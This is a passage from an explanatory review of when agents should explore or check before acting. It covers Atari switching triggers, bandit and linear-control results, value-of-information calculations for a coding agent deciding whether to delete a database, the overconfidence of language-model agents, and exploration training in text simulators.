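*V* is the agent's estimate of value, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent expected a total of 100, has collected 12 over ten steps, and now expects another 70. The study used a discount of 0.997, so the 70 counts as about 68 and the discrepancy is about 20. A large discrepancy suggests that the agent doesn't understand this part of the game well. But it can also come from luck. A slot machine with known odds would keep producing discrepancies even though there was nothing left to learn.

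A fixed threshold on *D* would be impractical, because games score on very different scales and the discrepancy tends to shrink as the agent learns. The researchers therefore used a self-adjusting threshold called homeostasis. The agent tracks the running average of *D* and how much it varies, then measures how far the latest value is above or below average, relative to that variation. The higher this measure, the more likely the agent is to start exploring. The probability rises steeply and is scaled so that switches happen at a chosen average rate. If that rate is 1 per cent and *D* follows a bell curve, the agent starts a period of exploring about 0.6 per cent of the time when *D* is average, and about 4.5 per cent of the time when *D* is two standard deviations above average.

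Unlike a fish, which stops exploring when its uncertainty stays low, the Atari agent keeps exploring at the same rate even when it predicts everything well, because its threshold adjusts itself. The threshold moves exploration to the most surprising moments without reducing the total. A separate bandit algorithm changed the total by choosing the rate for each game from four options between 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent, according to which had led to higher scores.

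In one comparison, two agents explored in the same way and for the same share of their steps, a tenth, in periods of ten steps. The agent with the blind trigger spread these periods evenly through the game, while the one with the informed trigger concentrated them in some parts and left long stretches without any. The informed trigger did better in both games shown, *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*. This is the study's clearest evidence that the timing of exploration matters as well as the amount.

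The best timing varied from game to game. In a wider comparison, the informed trigger clearly beat its blind equivalent only in *Frostbite*. In *Phoenix*, when agents explored at random, the only version to escape a poor strategy used a blind trigger and let bandits choose how long to spend in each mode. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agent used the same rule to enter and leave explore mode, so it explored much more than most of the successful agents. At least one version of within-game switching clearly helped in every game, but it was not the same version each time, so a developer who had to choose one in advance could expect a smaller benefit.

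The agents in the main comparison also differed in how their exploration rate was set. The agent that explored at single steps had a fixed rate of 1 per cent, whereas the switching agent could adjust its rate as it learned, so some of its advantage may come from this adjustment rather than from timing. Exploratory moves did not count towards the reported scores, so the study shows which timing helps an agent learn, but not which timing loses the least reward to exploration.

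### Later tests of switching

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the trigger. Kim and colleagues (2023) let the agent learn when to explore and reported better results than with an existing switching method. In *A Non-Monolithic Policy Approach of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Xuan and colleagues applied the Atari trigger to an agent that starts with a policy trained on recorded data. The agent keeps this old policy unchanged and trains a new one alongside it. When the old policy's value estimates stop matching the rewards, the new policy takes over for a fixed period.

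On a standard set of simulated control tasks, this agent did better than Policy Expansion, a method that chooses between an old and a new policy at every step. The researchers argue that frequent interruptions prevent the new policy from learning properly, which would be another reason to stay in each mode for longer. However, they tuned three settings of their method to each task. Their explore mode also pursues the ordinary task reward and counts as exploring only because the new policy is less settled, so the result is weaker evidence about periods devoted to gathering information.

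*Learning When to Switch*, from December 2025, tests a simpler switch. An agent explores a maze in a spiral and then switches to a path-finding algorithm that heads for the centre. One version switches after seeing 40 per cent of the maze. Another uses reinforcement learning to choose a threshold between 20 and 60 per cent, and reconsiders it every 50 steps. The table gives the average time to reach the centre over ten mazes of each size.

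| Maze size | Never switches | Switches at 40 per cent | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 14.2 s | 12.8 s | 11.0 s |
| 32 × 32 | 60.0 s | 45.8 s | 39.6 s |
| 64 × 64 | 359.2 s | 226.6 s | 160.6 s |

The learned threshold was fastest at every size, but the agent may not have learned much. It starts learning from scratch in each maze. A 16 × 16 maze has 256 cells, so an agent that never revisited a cell would reach 60 per cent coverage after about 154 steps, with time for only three decisions. The study tests no fixed threshold other than 40 per cent, so a fixed 20 or 30 per cent might have been just as fast. The designer also influenced the learned threshold by giving the agent extra reward for switching at between 30 and 50 per cent. No version explores a little all the time, so the study compares ways of switching only with each other and with never switching.

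The hawkmoth simulation described earlier is a better comparison because one of its controllers explored all the time for an information bonus. Sharafeldin and colleagues set the size of that bonus so that this controller ended up about as uncertain as the one that switched by threshold. The switching controller's advantage in three of the four training conditions therefore can't come simply from having more information about the flower. It may come from using that information better, because its separate network for exploiting never has to balance reward against information.

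The advantage was less consistent when the researchers changed the flowers or weakened the agent's senses after training. On flat flowers with a cross pattern, the switching controller had the highest average success under all three changes. On funnel-shaped flowers, some other controllers beat it when vision got worse. When the curvature of those flowers changed, it did about as well as a controller that switched once at a preset time. The switching controller also did worse on flat flowers with a cross when its measure of uncertainty ignored disagreement between touch and vision. That disagreement could have led it to keep exploring.

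### Why committing once doubles regret

The doubled regret that Garivier and colleagues proved comes from what each agent has to rule out when it doesn't know the gap Δ between the two averages. Each trial of an option gives *d*²/2 of evidence against an error of size *d* in its measured average. The committing agent has tried both options equally often, so both averages are uncertain. It might choose wrongly because the true average is Δ/2 lower than measured for the option that looks better and Δ/2 higher for the other. After *n* trials of each option, the evidence against this is *n*Δ²/4. For a run of *T* rounds, the agent needs evidence of about log *T*, which takes 4 log *T*/Δ² trials of each option.

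An agent that mixes exploring and exploiting chooses the better option so often that its estimate of that option's average is almost exact. It can misjudge which option is better only if its estimate for the worse option is off by the full Δ. After *n* trials of the worse option, the evidence against such an error is *n*Δ²/2, so 2 log *T*/Δ² trials are enough. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, these formulas give about 1,380 trials of the worse option for the committing agent and 690 for the mixing one.

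The result holds for long runs. In the researchers' simulations, a committing agent did very well on short runs, and the others overtook it only when *T*Δ² was much larger than 10. With a gap of 0.2, that means runs much longer than 250 rounds. Having more options can also reduce the penalty. If there are *K* options and all but one are equally poor, a well-designed committing agent has at most 1 + 1/√(*K* − 1) times the lowest possible regret in the long run. This limit is twice the lowest possible regret with two options, and a third above it with ten. The researchers conjecture that the penalty stays close to a factor of two when two options are much better than the rest.

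The theorem counts against making one final choice, but not against switching repeatedly. *Double Explore-then-Commit* describes an agent that runs the cycle twice. After first exploring, the agent spends a long time using the option that looks better, until it knows that option's average well. It then tests only the option it rejected. By this point it needs no more evidence than the mixing agent. An agent can therefore keep exploring and exploiting entirely separate without losing anything in the long run, if it rechecks its choice.

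### Why plain noise is enough for a linear system

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, study a controller that can measure a system's whole state but starts without a model of how the system responds to its inputs. The next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the input, plus random noise. The controller's penalty combines squared error and squared effort, and its regret is the extra penalty compared with the best fixed linear rule.

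This controller has to explore a little, because following a good rule can produce data that don't identify the system. Suppose the next state is *ax* + *bu* plus noise, and the controller always pushes with *u* = −0.5*x*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the next state is 0.5*x* plus noise. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1.4, it is the same. The controller can't tell these systems apart however long it runs, although they call for different rules. Adding random pushes makes it possible to distinguish them.

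Simchowitz and Foster's method adds random noise to every push but otherwise acts as if its current estimates were correct. It re-estimates the system after 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and uses weaker noise each time. Simchowitz and Foster prove that the method's regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, *T*, and that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system. Its regret also grows as slowly as possible with the number of inputs and state variables. The method needs to start with a rule that keeps the system stable, since otherwise the system might go out of control before the estimates were good enough.

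The square root comes from balancing two losses. Noise with variance σ² adds a loss of about σ²*T* over *T* steps. It also leaves a squared error of about 1/(σ²*T*) in the estimates, so acting on them for *T* steps adds a loss of about 1/σ². For 10,000 steps, the two losses are equal when σ² is 0.01, and each is about 100.

By the same rough calculation, the timing of the exploring hardly matters here. A controller could instead add noise with a variance of 1 for the first 100 steps and none afterwards. The noise would add about 100 to the loss, and the remaining squared error of about 0.01 would add about 99 over the other 9,900 steps, so the total is almost the same. Noise a tenth as large adds a hundredth as much loss and gives a hundredth as much information, so the controller can spread its exploring thinly or do it all at once. The theorem shows that complicated exploring is unnecessary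 for this problem, but not that separate periods of exploring are harmful. An agent in a bandit problem doesn't have this freedom, because at each step it must try the worse option fully or not at all.

Constant noise also protects against exploring too little, which can happen with robust plans for gathering information. The controller in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026) includes exploring in its objective, but may still never gather enough information to remove its uncertainty. Adding a suitable random perturbation, however small, makes the uncertainty shrink to zero in the long run. But undirected noise can waste effort. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) shows that a controller with only a few possible models to choose between needs to disturb only the parts of the system where those models differ.

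### When switching is worth it

The problems in these studies differ in ways that explain much of the disagreement.

| Problem | What the agent doesn't know | Does uncertainty grow back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fish | Its position | Yes, with every disturbance | Bursts beat constant noise of fixed strength |
| Atari games | Which actions lead to reward | Sometimes, when it reaches a new part of the game | Periods within a game did best on average |
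| Two-option bandit | Two fixed averages | No | Committing once doubles regret, but checking again removes the penalty |
| Linear system | How the system responds | No | Plain noise is near-optimal |

Repeated switching is most useful when uncertainty returns. The bandit's averages and the linear system's response never change, so the agent can explore less and less, and a schedule fixed in advance works well. The fish's uncertainty returns whenever the water moves it, and a trigger lets the controller respond to how much has returned. Many systems fall between these extremes. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) considers one that stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. When its controller detects a change, it restarts and runs a new block of exploring, much like the bandit method that restarts when rewards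 no longer match its estimates.

Whether the agent can see the state affects how quickly uncertainty returns. Simchowitz and Foster's controller observes the state directly, so disturbances don't make it uncertain about the state. They also help it learn how the system responds, because they move the system. The fish's controller already has a model of how the body responds, so disturbances only add uncertainty about the fish's position. But if a hidden state never changes and the agent can remember what it found, exploring thoroughly once may be enough.

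The better choice also depends on whether the agent can explore and do its task at the same time. In the earlier calculation, constant exploring used 1 unit of effort a second and short bursts used 1.33. Suppose that exploring also interrupts the task, and that each second of it, however gentle, is as bad as using *c* more units of effort. Constant exploring then uses the equivalent of 1 + *c* units a second. Very short bursts still use about 1.33, so they are better when *c* is more than about a third. *c* is close to zero for a website that can test a new layout on a few visitors while it serves the rest, and high for a robot that has to put down its tools to look around.

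Starting and stopping can also take effort. If each burst takes an extra *s* units, the bursts in this example are worthwhile only when *c* is greater than 0.33 + *s*. The controller could waste less effort by keeping the variance between 0.8 and 1.2, which takes about 1.04 units a second, but it would then need two and a half bursts a second instead of one, each taking an extra *s* units. The larger *s* is, the stronger the case for rare, large bursts, or none at all, over frequent, small ones. Switching can also be slow in clinical trials, where doctors may have to wait months for results before they can change the treatment. A version of *Double Explore-then-Commit* for such cases needs only a fixed number of updates, however many patients take part, and still has the lowest possible regret in the long run.

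The coding agent with two databases meets several of the conditions for separate periods of exploring and exploiting. A single command either reads or deletes, and useful reading often takes several steps in a row. The agent can easily switch from deleting to reading, so it can stop whenever something looks wrong. It should do most of its exploring at the start, unless other people are changing the server.

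The fish's trigger would still be a poor guide for this agent, because the trigger responds to any uncertainty. The agent may know almost nothing about a table it will never touch, but reading that table would not help it decide what to delete.

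## When should an agent check before it acts?

An agent should check when the expected improvement in its next decision outweighs the effort of checking. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the *value of information*, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966. To calculate it, the agent considers each possible result of a check and averages how well it expects to do by taking the best action after seeing that result. It then subtracts how well it expects to do by taking the best action now. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents. The agent subtracts a penalty for each check from that check's value, then picks the check with the highest net value, or acts at once if no check has a positive net value.

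Not counting the resources used to gather it, information never has negative value for an agent that reasons correctly, because the agent can always ignore it. Its value is zero when no possible result would change what the agent does.

### Listening for a tiger

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the idea with an agent that faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward. The agent earns 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game continues with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

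Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average. If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, it is 85 per cent sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5. A second sound from the left makes it about 97 per cent sure and raises the value of opening the right-hand door to about 6.7. In the long run, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65 per cent of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

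The agent gets no reward for information. It listens because listening helps it choose the right door, just as the cart in the section on control moved away from its target to find out where it was. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world, since most actions do some of both.

An agent with only one move left will also listen, although it can't use what it hears. The game has no way to do nothing without a penalty, and listening has the smallest penalty of the moves that don't open a door. So an agent that takes a sensing action doesn't always need information.

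### A database that is probably stale

Suppose a coding agent is 95 per cent sure that a database is a stale copy that nobody uses. Deleting a stale copy gains 10, deleting a live database loses 1,000, and leaving the database alone gains nothing. The expected value of deleting it now is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so without more information the agent should leave it alone.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) gives a formula for how sure the agent must be to act. If a wrong action loses *C* and a right one gains *B*, acting is better than not acting when the probability of being right is above *C*/(*C* + *B*). Here that is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent.

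The agent can also run a check that costs 1 and is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the database is stale and when it is live. We assume for now that errors in repeated checks are independent.

| Readings so far | Chance the database is stale | Value of deleting now | Value of one more check, then acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | −40.5 | 2.55 |
| One "live" | 67.9% | −314.6 | −1 |
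| One "stale" | 99.4% | 4.13 | 7.37 |
| Two "stale" | 99.9% | 9.34 | 8.34 |

The first check returns "stale" 86 per cent of the time. If the agent deletes the database after a "stale" reading and otherwise leaves it alone, it gains 3.55 on average, or 2.55 after the deduction of 1 for the check. After one "stale" reading, deleting is worth 4.13, but a second check is worth 7.37 because a "live" reading would stop the agent from deleting. After two "stale" readings, a third check can't change the decision, because the agent would still delete after one "live" reading. Even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth only about 0.65 at that point, less than the deduction for a check.

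An agent that can check as often as it likes should use the same rule as in the tiger problem and stop checking when one reading has come up two more times than the other. This earns about 6.34 on average. The agent only has to count readings to follow the rule, so a designer could work out the rule in advance for a decision that comes up often.

The assumption of independent errors matters because reading the same log twice repeats any error in the first reading and adds nothing. The agent would learn more by checking when the database last received data and then looking for open connections. Even those checks could both give wrong answers if the agent had connected to the wrong server.

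### When looking one probe ahead is not enough

The table's last column assumes the agent will act after one more check. Planners call this a *myopic* rule, and designers often use it because the number of possible sequences of checks grows exponentially. It works in the example above, but not if deleting a live database loses 10,000.

The agent must now be about 99.9 per cent sure before deleting. One "stale" reading makes it only 99.4 per cent sure, so it would leave the database alone whatever the check showed. A single check is therefore worth nothing on its own, and an agent with a myopic rule never checks. But two "stale" readings would make the agent sure enough to delete. If it checks a second time only when the first reading is "stale", it nets about 0.84. With no limit on checks, it can net about 5.09.

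Heckerman and colleagues describe this problem and suggest a partial remedy. If no single test is worth its cost, the agent ranks the tests and calculates the combined value of the top two, then the top three, and so on. If any group is worth its cost, the agent runs the first test and repeats the calculation. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) proposes a similar method for noisy experiments, where the value of repeating an experiment can rise slowly at first and then quickly. The method finds the number of repeats with the highest average value per experiment and uses that average to choose the next experiment. In the database example, a fixed set of three checks has the highest average, about 2.14 per check. Each check costs only 1, so the agent should start checking.

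Myopic rules are often good enough in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) explains that these rules rest on an unstated assumption that the value of measuring grows more slowly than the resources it uses. The assumption fails when one result is too weak to change a decision but several together could. This is likely when a mistake would have serious consequences, so a myopic agent may never gather the evidence it needs for its most important decisions.

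Radner and Stiglitz showed a general form of this problem in 1984, when they proved that a very small amount of information can be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that even a little information has some value if the experiment suits the decision. Suppose a different check proves that a database is stale for one stale database in ten, and otherwise shows nothing. It provides only about 0.007 bits of information on average, while the 90 per cent check provides about 0.115. But with 10,000 at stake, this check is worth 0.95 before costs, and a single 90 per cent check is worth nothing. An agent that can choose its checks should therefore look for one that could settle the decision, even if it is unlikely to.

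### Why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger

Many language-model agents instead ask a question when their confidence or entropy crosses a threshold. *Value of Information* (2026) contrasts this method with calculating what the answer is worth. Like the fish's trigger, such a threshold responds even to uncertainty that doesn't affect the task. The agent has only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the database, but it might have one bit about which software version runs on a server it will never use. If it checks whenever uncertainty is above half a bit, it will investigate that server and not the database it may delete. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 bits would make it check both.

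Such a threshold also leaves out the size of the possible loss. Suppose the database has a backup, so deleting it while it is live loses only 20. Deleting it at once is now worth 8.5. The agent is as uncertain as before, but the check is worth nothing, because deleting would still be worth about 0.36 after a "live" reading, and so the agent would delete the database whatever the check showed.

Uncertainty is a better trigger when nearly all of it affects the task. The simulated fish with triggered excitation was uncertain about its own position and velocity, which it always needed to know to stay in place. An uncertainty threshold is also easier to compute, since the agent doesn't have to estimate the consequences of its mistakes.

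Whichever measure an agent uses, separate thresholds for starting and stopping keep it from switching constantly, as they did for the simulated moth. How far apart they should be depends on how much reward the agent loses by switching. Suppose pausing the task loses 3 points of reward and each check loses 1. A working agent should then pause for a single check only if the check is worth more than 4 points. Once it has paused, the 3 points are already lost, so it should continue as long as the next check is worth more than 1. (An agent that expects to run several checks can spread the loss from pausing over all of them.) If the gap between the thresholds is much wider than the loss from switching justifies, the agent will switch too late in both directions.

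### Where an agent's probabilities come from

So far the agent has known its chances exactly, but a language-model agent usually has only a text record of what it has done and seen. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that no amount of reasoning over this text can replace explicitly updated probabilities.

That seems too strong for small problems. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a puzzle with a prize in one of three boxes. The agent could look inside a box before choosing, but each look shrank the prize to a fixed fraction of its value. The best policy is to choose a box once its probability is above that fraction. If each look leaves 80 per cent of the prize, for example, the agent should choose once it is more than 80 per cent sure. The model followed the best policy in 94 of 100 puzzles when the prompt gave the starting probabilities,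 and in 23 when it did not. The drop isn't surprising, since the best policy depends on those probabilities, but the 94 shows that a small model can judge whether a look is worth the smaller prize if it has accurate probabilities. With reasoning turned off, it followed the best policy in only 20 puzzles even when it had the probabilities.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that models' estimates are a bigger problem than how they use them. They offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for solving a programming task and charged a dollar for failing. Each model could solve about half the tasks. All the models overestimated their chances, even after seeing themselves fail, but their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. (The researchers allowed each model its own attitude to risk, which makes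 this test easier to pass.)

More recent models are also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reviewing the result, and after a review with instructions to look for bugs.

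| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

In October 2026, *Blind Spots* reported smaller gaps between predicted and actual success for some newer models on command-line tasks. Before starting work, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

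A developer can partly correct overconfidence by comparing past estimates with results. Ding and colleagues did this for a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 62 percentage points to 3. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar correction for agents, because their scores help rank cases but cannot be read as probabilities.

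An agent's estimates must distinguish likely successes from likely failures to help anyone decide which tasks to check. Calibration alone does not ensure this. An agent that succeeded 35 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every task a 35 per cent chance, but its estimates would not show which tasks were more likely to fail. When Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before the work began and compared one success with one failure, the success had the higher estimate only 53 to 64 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

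Estimates made during the work were no better as a trigger for checking. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked, the average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent at the quarter mark to 17 per cent at the three-quarter mark. It fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed, so an agent that paused to check whenever this estimate dropped would interrupt good and bad runs alike. Barkan and colleagues found that the confidence of several earlier Claude models instead rose as they worked. In that study the working model estimated its own chances, which may partly explain the difference.

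Training can improve these estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for stating a confidence close to the outcome, where success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Its average calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was less able to tell which attempts at the same task would succeed. Its estimates would therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person than for deciding when to check during a task.

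*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates confidence from the record of an agent's whole run, and its method did better than other methods on eight benchmarks. But an estimate based on the whole run comes too late to prevent a deletion that can't be undone.

These studies mostly measure whether an agent will succeed at a task, but the database decision depends on whether a particular fact is true. An agent might expect to fail because the task is hard, and another check may not help with that. It might also be sure it will succeed because it has assumed something false. *ACCORD* (2026) finds that agents treat gathering information as optional when they are confident enough in their prior assumptions, even if those assumptions don't fit the current environment.

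Overconfidence is most damaging when a mistake would cause serious harm. In the original database example, an agent that puts the chance of a live database at 0.1 per cent or less will delete without checking, because even a perfectly accurate check would not seem worthwhile. If 5 per cent of such databases are in fact live, the agent loses 40.5 on average. Small tests can't rule out this kind of error, because an agent that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 100 trials. For rare but very harmful mistakes, a fixed rule to check first may therefore be safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

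Following a fixed rule may also reduce an agent's reward only slightly. Ding and colleagues trained an agent to load data files whose format it had to guess or test. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it always ran a test before its first attempt, even when a failed attempt was penalized less than a test. When the researchers also gave it probabilities predicted from the file's name, it adapted to the penalties, but its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

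### Possibilities the agent never considered

Even a well-calibrated agent can calculate the value of information only for the possibilities and probes it considers. Liu and colleagues point out that this calculation can rank the available probes but can't add any that the designers left out.

A missing possibility is harder to notice. Suppose the agent considers only whether the database is stale or live, but the database is a stale copy that holds the company's only record of old invoices. Every check for recent activity would correctly return "stale" and make the agent more willing to delete. If 1 per cent of stale copies were irreplaceable and deleting one also lost 1,000, the value of deleting after two "stale" readings would fall from 9.34 to about −0.75. The agent would still delete, because its calculation leaves out this possibility, and more checks for recent activity would not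 reveal it.

Piermont (2019) explains in *Unforeseen Evidence* that ordinary Bayesian updating does not apply to an event that never had a probability. An agent may also never see evidence that its view is incomplete. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, so they never have a reason to skip the ritual and find out they are wrong.

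A designer can make an agent reserve some probability for "something else", although there is no obvious way to choose the amount. The designer can also add checks that don't depend on a particular hypothesis, such as asking what the database is for. The agent can also stop and explore when an observation fits none of the possibilities it has considered, but this works only if it notices the mismatch before doing something it can't undo.

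Agents often don't check before they act. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that in 68 of the failed runs studied (72 per cent), an agent had received evidence against its mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68. These figures overstate how often agents ignore evidence in general, because they leave out runs that succeeded after an agent noticed a problem. But *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) finds that when agents came across a ready-made solution and did not use it, they usually did not mention it in their reasoning.

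A check helps only to the extent that the agent acts on the result. Suppose the agent with the 95 per cent database deleted it nine times in ten even after a "live" reading. Checking once would then give an average result of about −37, only slightly better than the −40.5 from deleting without checking.

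## Do language-model agents explore their environment enough?

Many language-model agents discover little about their environment, which limits what they can act on. In three simulated environments, small models that were free to explore discovered less than a third of what was there, while the strongest model discovered about 90 per cent. Training a model only to complete tasks made it explore less. Researchers can reverse this by rewarding exploration, but most of their agents explore only once, before they start work. Fewer studies examine whether agents do better if they can explore again when something goes wrong.

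### Exploring without a task

Ye and colleagues measured how much agents discover when a prompt tells them to explore but gives them no task. They used three text-based simulations. In ALFWorld an agent moves around a house and handles objects, in ScienceWorld it runs simple experiments, and in TextCraft it gathers materials and makes things from hidden recipes. The agent had up to 100 steps and could stop earlier if it judged that it had seen enough.

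The researchers used each simulator's records to list *checkpoints*: the places an agent can reach, the important objects, and the actions that work on them. A room counts once the agent receives its description, and an action counts only if it succeeds. An agent's coverage is the share of these checkpoints it reaches. A program checks this by matching text, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

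Each model then wrote a summary of what it had found. To test whether the summaries were useful, the researchers gave them to a single agent, an untrained Qwen3-4B, and measured how its success on later tasks changed.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the other agent's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
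| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Task training lowered the coverage of both models that received it. Qwen2.5-7B mostly stopped sooner, averaging 7 to 12 steps per environment instead of 37 to 63. Qwen3-4B explored for longer in ALFWorld after training but still covered slightly less. In one run, a task-trained model typed "done" as its first action and then wrote notes saying it needed to explore. This kind of training never rewards an agent for looking around without a goal. It also mostly refines behaviour the model already shows, as *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) points out.

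Claude Opus 4.5's notes helped most in ScienceWorld, where they raised the other agent's success rate from 5.2 to 16.9 per cent. The evidence that poor notes do harm is weaker. The losses are small, and they don't follow coverage, because Qwen3-4B's notes did less harm after task training than before it. ALFWorld has 274 test tasks, so chance could easily move a success rate of 31 per cent by two or three points. The three losses behind Qwen2.5-7B's average also match, to a tenth of a point, those the paper reports for Qwen2.5-7B acting on its own notes, so that row may not come from the same agent as the other rows.

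### Training agents to explore

To make agents explore more, Ye and colleagues rewarded coverage directly. In a task episode, the reward still depends only on success. In an exploring episode the model has no task, and its reward is its coverage. It attempts each episode eight times, and training favours the attempts that score above average. There were five task episodes for every exploring one. (The paper's main text describes training steps that alternate between the two kinds, while its appendix puts both kinds in every batch.)

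The researchers then compared agents that start the task immediately with agents that explore first and write a summary. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success across the three environments.

| Training | Acts directly | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploring only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploring | 77.2% | 79.5% |

More than half of the improvement from 73.9 to 79.5 per cent came from the training, before the researchers added an exploring phase. Training on exploration alone doubled the untrained model's success, although the model never earned a reward for completing a task. Some of that gain may come from learning which commands the simulators accept.

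In failed runs, 63.4 per cent of the actions of the agent trained only on tasks were repeats, compared with 24.9 per cent for the agent trained on both exploration and tasks. The agent with both kinds of training also recovered from about a fifth of its errors, while the task-trained agent recovered from none. One task was to cool a mug in a fridge and put it on a coffee machine. The task-trained agent found the mug but tried to cool it while standing away from the fridge, got the reply "Nothing happens", and repeated the command until it had used all 100 steps. The agent with both kinds of training finished in seven steps, because it had learned while exploring that it must stand next to things to use them.

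Exploration training also helped when the environment changed. The researchers made versions of ALFWorld with objects in new places, containers that started closed, or extra objects similar to the target. The task-trained agent did much worse in these versions. The agent with both kinds of training had the smallest drop in performance when it explored first.

Too much exploration training lowered task success. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 84.6 per cent of tasks after task training alone, and on 90.5 per cent after training with five task episodes for every exploration episode. With that ratio reversed, it succeeded on 79.5 per cent.

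The method needs a list of everything worth finding, which a simulator can supply but a company's server can't. Coverage also treats every checkpoint as equally valuable. The researchers filter the list for relevance, but an agent can still earn reward for facts that no later decision will use. Uncertainty alone is a poor trigger for exploring for the same reason. *LatentGym* (2026) instead trains agents across related tasks. This generally improved both exploring and exploiting compared with training on single tasks. In the word-guessing game Hangman, exploring improved by 20 to 62 per cent.

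### When an exploring phase helps

After training on both kinds of episode, the exploring phase added 2.3 points to Qwen3-4B's success. The phase also gave the agent extra steps, and Ye and colleagues don't report how an agent that acts directly performs with the same number of extra steps. Extra steps alone are not enough, since the task-trained agent also had them and gained nothing. But an agent trained to explore might have used the extra steps just as well in the middle of a task.

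A short exploring phase can be worse than none. Notes from only ten steps of exploring lowered the success of an untrained Qwen3-4B, even when a model with exploration training wrote them. In ten steps, an agent may find a few objects but learn none of the rules for using them, and an agent given such limited notes may then rely on them too much.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, tried a longer exploration phase on WebArena, a test with 812 tasks on self-hosted websites. Before any task, GPT-4.1 explored each site ten times for up to 30 steps, each time as a different user. On a travel site, for example, it might play a first-time visitor who tries to search for a flight without choosing a date. After each action, a model wrote a rule about what changed. Another model later removed trivial and repeated rules, and the rest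 went into the prompt for every task on that site.

With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4.1's success rate on tasks that involve several sites rose from 2 to 23 per cent (from about one task to eleven, out of 48). Its success rate also rose from 29 to 42 per cent on the Reddit site and by three percentage points on the map site, but fell by three or four points on the two shopping sites and the software-project site. The researchers suggest that when a site works as expected, the rules add little and make the prompt longer.

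The paper reports that GPT-4.1's overall success rate rose from 30 to 35 per cent. However, weighting each site's score by its number of tasks gives a starting figure of about 34 per cent, so the gain is only about one point. For the weaker GPT-4o mini, the site scores support the reported rise from 12 to 18 per cent.

GPT-4o mini did slightly better still, at 19 per cent, when it explored the sites itself. This seems to conflict with the finding that small models' notes do harm, but the difference may come from the procedure. Chen and colleagues gave the explorer ten different roles and had it record a rule after every step, while the small models in the checkpoint study had to decide for themselves what to try and when to stop. Filtering the rules also helped. In a test of calling software functions, GPT-4.1 succeeded 55.5 per cent of the time without exploring, 61 per cent with unfiltered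 rules and 64 per cent with filtered ones.

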